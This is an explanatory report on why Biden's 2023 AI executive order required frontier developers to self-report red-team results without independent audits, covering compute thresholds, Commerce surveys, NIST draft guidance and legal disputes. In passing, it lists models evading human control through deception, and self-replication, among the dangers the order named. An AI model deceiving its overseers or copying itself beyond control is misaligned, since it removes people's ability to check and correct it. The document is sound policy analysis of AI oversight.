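# The absence of independent audits of frontier AI models under the 2023 US executive order

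## What was the 2023 order, and what is an independent audit?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Presidents can issue one, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. Among other things, this order required the developers of the largest AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. It did not require anyone outside the company to check those results, and critics objected to the omission.

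The order was very broad. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies across eight policy areas, including visas for AI specialists, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Section 4 covered safety and security and contained 27 requirements. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the standards agency NIST had to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the Department of Energy had to build tools for spotting nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The section also dealt with power grids and other critical infrastructure, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, labels for AI-generated images, and models whose internal settings anyone can download.

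Section 4 required NIST to start work on guidance and benchmarks "for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and it required two departments to consult outside model evaluators where appropriate. These were tasks for agencies, and nothing in the section obliged a developer to give an auditor access.

Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The AI order was one of more than seventy measures revoked (Federal Register, 2025). The new order's opening statement of reasons covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI. The new order also told White House officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked measures, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

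### Which models the order covered

The reporting duty applied to companies developing what the order called a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means that it has dangerous uses as well as ordinary ones. Under the definition in the Federal Register text, such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

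- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. For example, a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

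Anyone can count a model's parameters, but people have to test a model to learn whether it is dangerously good at virology, and the order required information from companies before and during training. So the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

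A rule of thumb turns these figures into something easier to picture:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. *ScAn-Bench*, a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, explains where the 6 comes from. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of running a token forward through the model at about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so 4 more. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion tokens of training text (1.7 × 10^13):

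6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

That model falls just inside the order. With 3 percent less text it would fall just outside.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventy-fifth of the order's threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high. The same paper gives a figure of 1.6 × 10^23 for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A biological model of that size could therefore have crossed the order's lower threshold, even though the order's definition starts at tens of billions of parameters.

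The order had a matching threshold for data centres, set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs would take longer because they do not reach the theoretical maximum.

The main threshold may not have covered any models at first. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that it exceeded the compute used to train any model up to that time, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, finds that a threshold will eventually cover a large number of models unless it is raised over time. It also calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to score better on benchmarks. A regulator can use training compute to decide which developers to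 question, but it is very little evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

### Who does the testing

The order called the safety tests "AI red-teaming", a term from military and computer-security exercises in which one team plays the enemy. The Federal Register text defines it as organised testing that looks for an AI system's weaknesses, frequently under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Most often, a dedicated "red team" uses an adversary's methods to look for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour or openings for misuse. The definition does not require the red team to come from outside the company.

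An earlier White House initiative went further on this point, at least on paper. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, promised security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts". The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), committed the companies to internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for major public releases, and described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

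A company could meet the promise to use experts "in part" by hiring one consultant for one week. The text did not specify who would pick the experts, what they could see, or whether they could publish. It also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the signatories kept their promises.

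To check for themselves, Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies. The average score was 52 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, access to their models. A major limitation is that the scores rest on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. An outsider could not tell the difference, which illustrates why people ask for audits.

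### How an audit differs from a test

People use "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but much of the argument about the order depends on the differences between them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as the umbrella term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI models or systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, verification and audit. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which ends in assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

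Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A red team tries to trick the model into helping. An external evaluator might measure how often such tricks succeed and compare the result with other models. An auditor checks the announcement itself, including whether the developer ran the tests it described on the version it released, whether it left out bad results, and whether it followed its own written policy when it decided to release the model. This requires records and interviews as well as access to the model.

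| | Red-team testing | External evaluation | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The developer's staff, or outsiders it invites | A research group, contractor or government body | A qualified outside party free of conflicts of interest |
| Who chooses and pays | Usually the developer | Often the developer chooses, and it sometimes pays; public money funds government bodies | Often the audited company, under rules that protect the auditor's independence |
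| What they may see | Whatever the developer opens to them | Mostly what ordinary users see; sometimes early versions or internal documents | Non-public records, systems and staff, as far as the question requires |
| What standard they apply | None needed; the aim is to find flaws | A benchmark or research question, often with no pass mark | A stated law, technical standard, company policy or public claim |
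| Who receives the result | The developer, which decides what to pass on | The developer, and the public if the terms allow | The company's board, and outsiders who rely on the formal opinion, sometimes in shortened form |

The columns describe typical cases, and they overlap. Red-teaming done by outsiders is also external evaluation, and an audit may include both. An assessment described as external may not be fully independent of the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits which found that many supposedly external assessments were hybrids, in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

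Financial auditing is the usual comparison. A listed company prepares its own accounts, and an outside firm checks them against accounting standards and gives an opinion that investors can read. The company normally pays the firm, which does not disqualify the audit as long as someone polices the auditors. In the United States, an oversight board that Congress created in 2002 inspects and disciplines audit firms. The model is imperfect, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also note that the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors undertake to do.

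By this measure, AI had very little auditing even two years after the order. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", although they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill. If the order had required full audits in October 2023, hardly anyone would have been ready to supply them.

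### The criticism in two parts

The complaint about the 2023 order combines two separate claims. The first is that developers chose and ran their own tests, then described the results to the government. The second is that the government could do its own testing, through the US AI Safety Institute, only if the developer agreed.

Each claim needs a different remedy. A duty to hire an independent auditor would address self-reporting but would give the government no more power to test models. A legal right for a government laboratory to test any model above the threshold would remove the need for consent, but would not by itself show whether the developer had reported its own tests honestly.

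## What did developers have to report, and could the government check it?

The reporting duty is in section 4.2(a)(i) of the order. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one. According to the Federal Register text, companies had to supply "information, reports, or records", on an ongoing basis, about:

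- any current or planned work on training such a model, including the physical and computer security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", with a description of what the company had done to improve those results or make the model more secure.

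The guidance mentioned in the last item did not exist when the order was issued. NIST had 270 days to write it, until late July 2024, but companies had to start reporting by late January. Until the guidance existed, the order required a company to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas: helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; finding software flaws and building exploits for them; using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

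The stopgap was narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model, which also covered other weapons of mass destruction and the deception of human overseers. For example, the stopgap did not require a developer that had tested its model on nerve agents to report the results. The four areas were a minimum, so the Commerce Department could have asked for more.

### What the duty left out

The stopgap requirement covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. A company that had never tested its model for self-replication could comply with the order without reporting any results on it. On paper, this discouraged testing, because a developer that looked for dangerous abilities might have to report finding them. The incentive was probably weak in practice, because the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test, and an official who received a blank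 answer about biological weapons would likely ask why.

The wording for the period after NIST finished its guidance is a little stronger. It refers to a model's performance in tests based on that guidance, which seems to assume that the developer will run them. But the order told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to test, and did not require them to follow the guidelines.

The section did not require outside testing. A developer had to report who held the model's weights and how it protected them, but it did not have to give the government access to the model, either through a copy or through an account for government testers. Officials who doubted a test result had no right to repeat the test.

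The order also did not define a failing result, such as a level of performance that would make a model too dangerous to release, and Section 4.2 includes no power to delay a release. Yet Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar, The Independent reported.

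The order required companies to provide "records" as well as reports, which gave the government more access than the rest of the text suggests. The records of a red-team test could include the prompts, the model's answers and the logs of each attempt. The Commerce Department could therefore have asked for the evidence behind a reported result, although developers did not have to volunteer it.

### The first reports

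The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls, was responsible for collecting the information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the notice of a later proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saying that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data "so we can review it". She did not say what the government might do with the information, according to an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

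The White House announced the requirement on 29 January, as Norman-Diamond (2024) reported for Fox News. Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests by then, but according to The Independent they did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two developers could both report that they had tested whether their models help with biological weapons, even if one had asked its model fifty multiple-choice questions and the other had watched novices use its model in a laboratory.

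The survey relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to collect information from defence suppliers. Under the general rules for these surveys, which the bureau reproduces on its website, a company must give a complete and adequate answer on time, even if it has signed a confidentiality agreement with someone else. If it does not, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, though the prison term might deter its executives from refusing.

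The rules rely first on an authorised company official, who in a typical survey certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. But the same rules also let the bureau inspect a company's books, records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. So the government had a legal means of checking developers' answers, at least as far as documents and witnesses could settle the matter.

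Outsiders could not check the answers, because the bureau treats every survey response as confidential. It may publish one only if a senior official decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. In October 2024 the Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. It did not name the companies, describe any result or mention any inspection.

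### The rule that would have made reporting regular

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a "pilot survey" and announced a permanent replacement, which the government published as a proposed rule on 11 September 2024.

Under the proposal, a US company would email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above the order's compute threshold, or planned to within six months. The same would apply to companies acquiring very large computing clusters. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one, though it could ask for more time to clarify. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven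 quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth that was almost unlimited: other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. The proposed rule also dropped the reference to NIST's guidance from the item on red-team results, so the bureau could have asked about every kind of test without waiting for NIST. The list of topics was expressly open-ended, so officials could have asked which version of a model the company tested, how many times it tried and what it left out. In this respect the proposed rule was better than the order it was meant to carry out, although it still required no tests and gave the government no access to the model.

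The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's full-time work every quarter. The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences for a separate survey.

The proposal did not require developers to report test results before releasing a model, so under its quarterly timetable officials could receive them weeks after release. Suppose a developer tells the bureau on 15 April that it will start a training run in June. It answers the bureau's questions by mid-May, when there is no model to test. It sends another notice on 15 July and answers more questions by mid-August, with training still under way. The run ends in early September, the company spends three weeks on red-team tests, and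 it releases the model on 1 October. Its next notice is due on 15 October, and its answers are due within 30 days after the bureau's questions arrive. Officials might first see the test results in mid-November, six weeks after the model's release, even though the company met every deadline.

Several groups raised this problem in their comments on the proposal. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly notices might miss rapid breakthroughs and asked the bureau to request extra reports between quarters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it.

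Others wanted the bureau to have sources besides the company's official answers. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel for reports from employees and third parties. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested that the bureau interview employees from several teams every quarter, choosing them itself from the company's staff list. This would have been an inexpensive check on self-reporting. It is easier for a company to leave an embarrassing test out of a written answer than to be sure that none of the people who ran it will mention it to an official.

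The bureau's proposed rule says the government needs the information to judge whether AI models are reliable enough for military equipment, whether it should stimulate their development, and whether the defence industry is ready for an enemy that uses them. The bureau's press release went further and called the information vital to ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", although neither document set any such standards.

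The rule never took effect. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations, but in July 2026 that part still ended at section 702.6 in the official online edition, eCFR's *Title 15*. The general survey powers, including subpoenas and inspections, remain in force.

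### How far NIST's guidance got

NIST did not finish its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models either. Its US AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024, about when the order required. It released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the order was revoked, and gave the public until 15 March to comment (NIST, 2025). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both consultations in its timeline of the document but no final version.

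The stopgap therefore applied for as long as the order was in force, unless a draft open for comment counts as guidance. Developers never had to report results from tests designed to a finished government standard.

This is a pity, because the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) had sensible advice on the weaknesses of self-reporting. It recommends that testers get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting the prompts, adding software tools, training the model further or other means, a practice known as elicitation. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, it recommends that they allow for the gap when interpreting the results. It also asks them to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

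The draft advises developers to consider whether a red team is independent of the company and free of conflicting incentives. It recommends giving the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and recording how much time, access and expertise the team had. If the government had required such reports, officials could have judged how hard a developer had tried to find problems.

But the draft guidelines were voluntary and would have remained so once finalized. They also treated outside evaluators and auditors as a complement to the developer's own work. A company could have followed the draft closely without giving any outsider access to the model before release.

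NIST has since turned to benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until 31 March 2026 on another voluntary draft and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* announced a publication on the statistics of benchmark results. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, whereas red-teaming depends on the attacker's ingenuity and is harder to standardise. A best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly excludes red-team testing.

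### Why the tester's choices matter

The gap in the guidance matters because two honest testers can get very different numbers from the same model. Imagine that a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a certain computer system. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is one minus the chance that they all fail:

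P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^n = 1 − 0.8^n

A model that has a 20 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the company's policy treats a model as dangerous once its chance of success is more than half, this model passes a test that allows one attempt and fails a test that allows ten.

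The result depends just as much on whether the tester leaves the model's safeguards on. If the safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate per attempt falls from 20 percent to 2 percent.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success, safeguards off | Chance of at least one success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
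| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% |

A developer could truthfully report any number in this table. The 2 percent figure applies to an ordinary user who tries once. The 87 percent figure is closer to the danger from a criminal who uses a script to try repeatedly, if the company does not notice the first few dozen attempts and close the account.

Giving a model more attempts does not always make a test more realistic. The ten-attempt figure is realistic only if the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. But someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks and expensive materials to find out that the instructions were wrong. Ten answers, two of them correct, may be little more useful to that person than one answer with a 20 percent chance of being correct. The right number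 of attempts therefore depends on the threat, and testers have to justify the number they choose.

The 89 percent figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose that the 20 percent is an average over many tasks, and that the model always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest. Ten attempts at each task would then still give 20 percent. If the model instead solves half the tasks 40 percent of the time and never solves the other half, the one-attempt average is again 20 percent, but the ten-attempt figure is about 50 percent. An official who received only the average would need the results for each task to tell whether the ten-attempt figure was 20, 50 or 89 percent.

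Small samples can also mislead developers. A developer that tries the break-in once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it fail, and could then report in good faith that the model did not complete the task. Even if the developer makes 50 attempts and 10 succeed, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 9 to 31 percent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could then be anywhere from 61 to 98 percent.

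### What officials could have found out

A developer might test once whether its model can exploit a software flaw, see it fail and report the failure, even though the model succeeds one time in five. The order's stopgap required the developer to report this result, because finding and exploiting software flaws was one of the four listed areas, but did not specifically require it to say that it had tried only once. An alert official could have asked about this and demanded the log. Officials would then have known that the evidence was weak, but someone would have had to test the model again to learn its success rate, since neither they nor the company had made more attempts.

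A developer that ran both tests, got 20 percent and 89 percent, and reported only the lower figure would have broken the rules, because the stopgap covered the results of any testing in the listed areas. The higher figure would have been in the company's files and its staff's memories, and the bureau could have obtained it by inspecting records or taking sworn testimony. But the report itself would have looked complete, so officials would have needed a tip or a practice of checking even reports that gave no cause for suspicion, as auditors do.

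The government could have tested a model once it was on sale, using an ordinary account with the safeguards on. Officials needed the developer's permission to test it before release or with the safeguards off.

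## Why did the order not require outside audits, and who objected?

The order does not explain why it left developers to report on themselves, so the reasons have to be inferred from the law behind it and from officials' later statements. Limits on the president's legal authority are probably most of the reason. A president can impose a duty on a private company only under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the administration based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is much better suited to collecting information from companies than to auditing them.

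### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the government could get what it needed from industry. Mehra (2025) explains in *Executive Orders on AI* that three main parts remain. Title I lets the president move defence orders to the front of a company's queue. Title III provides loans, subsidies and other help to expand production of essential goods. Title VII contains various supporting powers.

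The order cites the act as a whole without saying which part it uses. The Institute for Law & AI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the main basis was probably section 705, in Title VII, which the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on for its surveys, subpoenas and inspections. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information from "any person", as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The limits are mostly procedural. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the government must make sure that no agency already has adequate data.

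Part of an audit would fit within this, since auditors spend much of their time reading records and questioning staff.

Rerunning the test is harder to fit under Section 705. The section covers inspection of a company's "property", and a lawyer could argue that a model is property and that the only useful way to inspect it is to use it. Ball and Frazier (2026) take a narrower view in *Kicking the Tires*, written when the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act. They read the information power as a means of administering the rest of the act, for example by finding weak points in supply chains that would matter in a war.

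A duty to hire a private auditor has even less support in the text. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and conduct its own inspections, but it does not mention requiring a company to pay for an outside inspection. The president could perhaps have required each report to include an outside auditor's opinion, on the theory that the opinion was another kind of report. But the section sets no safety standard for the auditor to apply and grants no power to block the release of a model that fails.

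Other parts of the act would have given the government more power, but at much greater legal risk. In a memo, the Institute for Law & AI considers whether the government could use Title I to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements, which could in principle have included an audit. The institute calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and notes that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

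In February 2026, the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act more forcefully, to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and describes this as an enormous escalation from a reporting duty that Republicans had called overreach. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

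### The case that even reporting went too far

The reporting duty met organised opposition before the first reports were due. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* described the dispute in January 2024. The administration argued that AI's threat to national security justified using the Defense Production Act. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, replied that there was no national emergency on AI.

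In February the attorneys general of twenty states, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's announcement, they argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence, but not supervise a new technology through mandatory testing and reporting. In the letter, as quoted by Fox News, they also warned that the government could use its control over AI for political ends, such as censoring answers in the name of fighting "disinformation". The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that the requirement violated developers' privacy and property rights.

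Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, set out the legal argument in more detail for a House hearing in March. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, whereas the reporting duty would mostly produce "reams of filings" and might discourage companies from building large models. He added that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills, and that the president could not use a defence statute to act before Congress did. He also regarded the act as an emergency power and saw no emergency, since the United States led the world in AI and had no shortage of it.

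The claim about an emergency is the weakest of these. Section 705 does not mention one, and Mehra, who also thinks the order was unlawful, quotes the act as covering defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The argument about production is better, but it would also count against the ordinary industry surveys that the bureau has long carried out under the same section, since those produce filings too. Chilson answers that the surveys help the government decide where to spend money on expanding production, and that the AI reports would not.

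The Institute for Law & AI considers the objections about production and emergency "legally dubious", but it finds the order's use of section 705 unusual and potentially troubling as executive overreach. Past surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time, while the order required information indefinitely. The bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When the first President Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he complained that using section 705 for peacetime industry surveys would intrude on American businesses.

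Mehra accepts that the section's broad language would give a president significant discretion over reporting requirements, but argues that those requirements must serve the national defence as the act defines it. Mehra draws a comparison with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under a broadly worded procurement law and insisted on a clear "nexus" between the order and the law's purposes. Mehra finds no such link in Biden's order, whose stated concerns included discrimination, lost jobs and unlabelled AI content.

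But those concerns come from the order's opening sections, which set out aims for the whole government. The reporting section refers to the national defence and to critical infrastructure, and the act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. The tests developers had to report began with biological weapons and software exploits. A duty confined to dangers like these looks defensible by Mehra's own standard. Mehra even expects courts to defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if its purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries.

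A compulsory audit would have been more vulnerable to legal challenge than the reporting duty. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in unclear statutes. Mehra suggests that the doctrine might apply to the reporting duty, but the economic argument for this seems weak, given the bureau's estimate that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. Requiring companies to open their models and offices to outside auditors would have cost more and been more intrusive, with less support in the statute's text.

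No court ruled on these legal questions while the order was in force. Nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo, and in January 2025, the month of the revocation, Mehra was still predicting how judges would rule. Much of the detailed legal criticism comes from a small group of connected writers. Chilson and Frazier work at the Abundance Institute, and Ball and Mehra have held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, although these ties do not make them wrong.

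### What the House hearing showed

Several opponents described a stronger order than the one Biden signed. At the March hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told members that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming", which the order did not require (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that companies would have to share their secrets with the Commerce Department daily, but the order required information "on an ongoing basis". Since opponents objected to mandatory testing that the order did not contain, they would probably have objected at least as strongly to mandatory audits.

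The fear of political interference had slightly more basis in the order's text. The order's definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so guidance from NIST could have brought such results into the reports. But the order gave officials no power to make a developer change a model's answers. They would have had to rely on informal pressure, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another opponent of the order, warned about at the hearing.

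Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution was the order's main defender among the witnesses. She rejected the word "overreach" and said the order followed years of consultation and voluntary guidance and prepared the way for a more responsible AI industry. When Mace asked whether developers should have to give the government all their test results, Turner Lee was the only witness to say yes, "especially in high stakes". She thought her colleagues were confusing surveillance with accountability. She defended the president's use of the Defense Production Act on the grounds that Congress had not acted. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, also praised the order but quoted earlier Republican witnesses who had called it a first step that Congress needed to follow up.

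Turner Lee and Chilson disagreed about nearly everything in the order, but both wanted Congress to make the rules. A statute could have settled the question of authority and required audits, which an executive order could not do, however strongly the president favoured audits.

### Standards, auditors, secrecy and speed

Even with clear legal authority, the administration would have had practical reasons to wait. Auditors need a standard, and in October 2023 the government had only just asked NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), called the evaluation of AI capabilities and risks "still an emerging field". It asked agencies to help create guidelines on how to design audits, what they should examine and how to certify auditors.

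There were also few people to do the audits. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, said a well-functioning system of AI audits could take years to build and would need a workforce of auditors independent enough to be useful, according to Government Technology.

These are good reasons for not requiring audits at once, but the order could have set a later date. It did something similar for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The Federal Register text required the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's voluntary AI framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Once the guidelines were complete, officials had 240 days to plan and take steps towards making suitable parts of them compulsory. The order contains no equivalent plan for model developers. The most likely explanation is again legal. Agencies already regulated much of the country's infrastructure, but none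 had general authority over the safety of frontier models.

At the March hearing Mace asked whether the Commerce Department could protect developers' secrets from China, noting that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Thierer and Chilson said no, while Turner Lee said yes. Mace also cited a warning by John Villasenor, Turner Lee's colleague at Brookings, that the order could create a target list for an adversary planning espionage or attacks on American computing centres.

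Giving outside auditors access would add to a real danger, because more people could leak something or be hacked. But this is more an argument about how to conduct an audit than about whether to have one. Auditors can work at the company's offices without moving the model's weights. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully discloses confidential information obtained under section 705 also faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, although that would not stop a foreign hacker.

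The order's statement of principles says that the government should address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". Opponents thought the order had already failed to do this. Thierer accused it of treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", and Mace worried that developers would take their technology abroad. An audit that a company must pass before release could delay a product, but an annual check on whether the company had reported its tests honestly need not. The size of the burden was mostly guesswork. Mehra expected the reporting duty to impose significant costs but acknowledged that specific dollar amounts were not readily available.

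### Where the order came closer to outside checks

The order's references to auditing and outside evaluators were all instructions to government agencies. In the Federal Register text, section 4.1(a) focuses NIST's auditing guidance on model capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. An audit of a developer's conduct would also have to cover its records, decisions and public claims, which the provision does not mention.

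Under section 4.1(b), the Department of Energy had to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and "third-party evaluators" about its own testing tools, but only "as appropriate". The evaluators gained no right to examine a company's model.

Section 10.1, on the government's own use of AI, came closest to requiring outside audits. It required the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies, including recommendations on "external testing for AI" and on "independent evaluation of vendors' claims" about how well their products work and how they reduce risks. Independently checking a vendor's claims is very close to an audit. But the guidance only had to include recommendations on these subjects, while the same section called for "required minimum risk-management practices" where the government's use of AI affects people's rights or safety.

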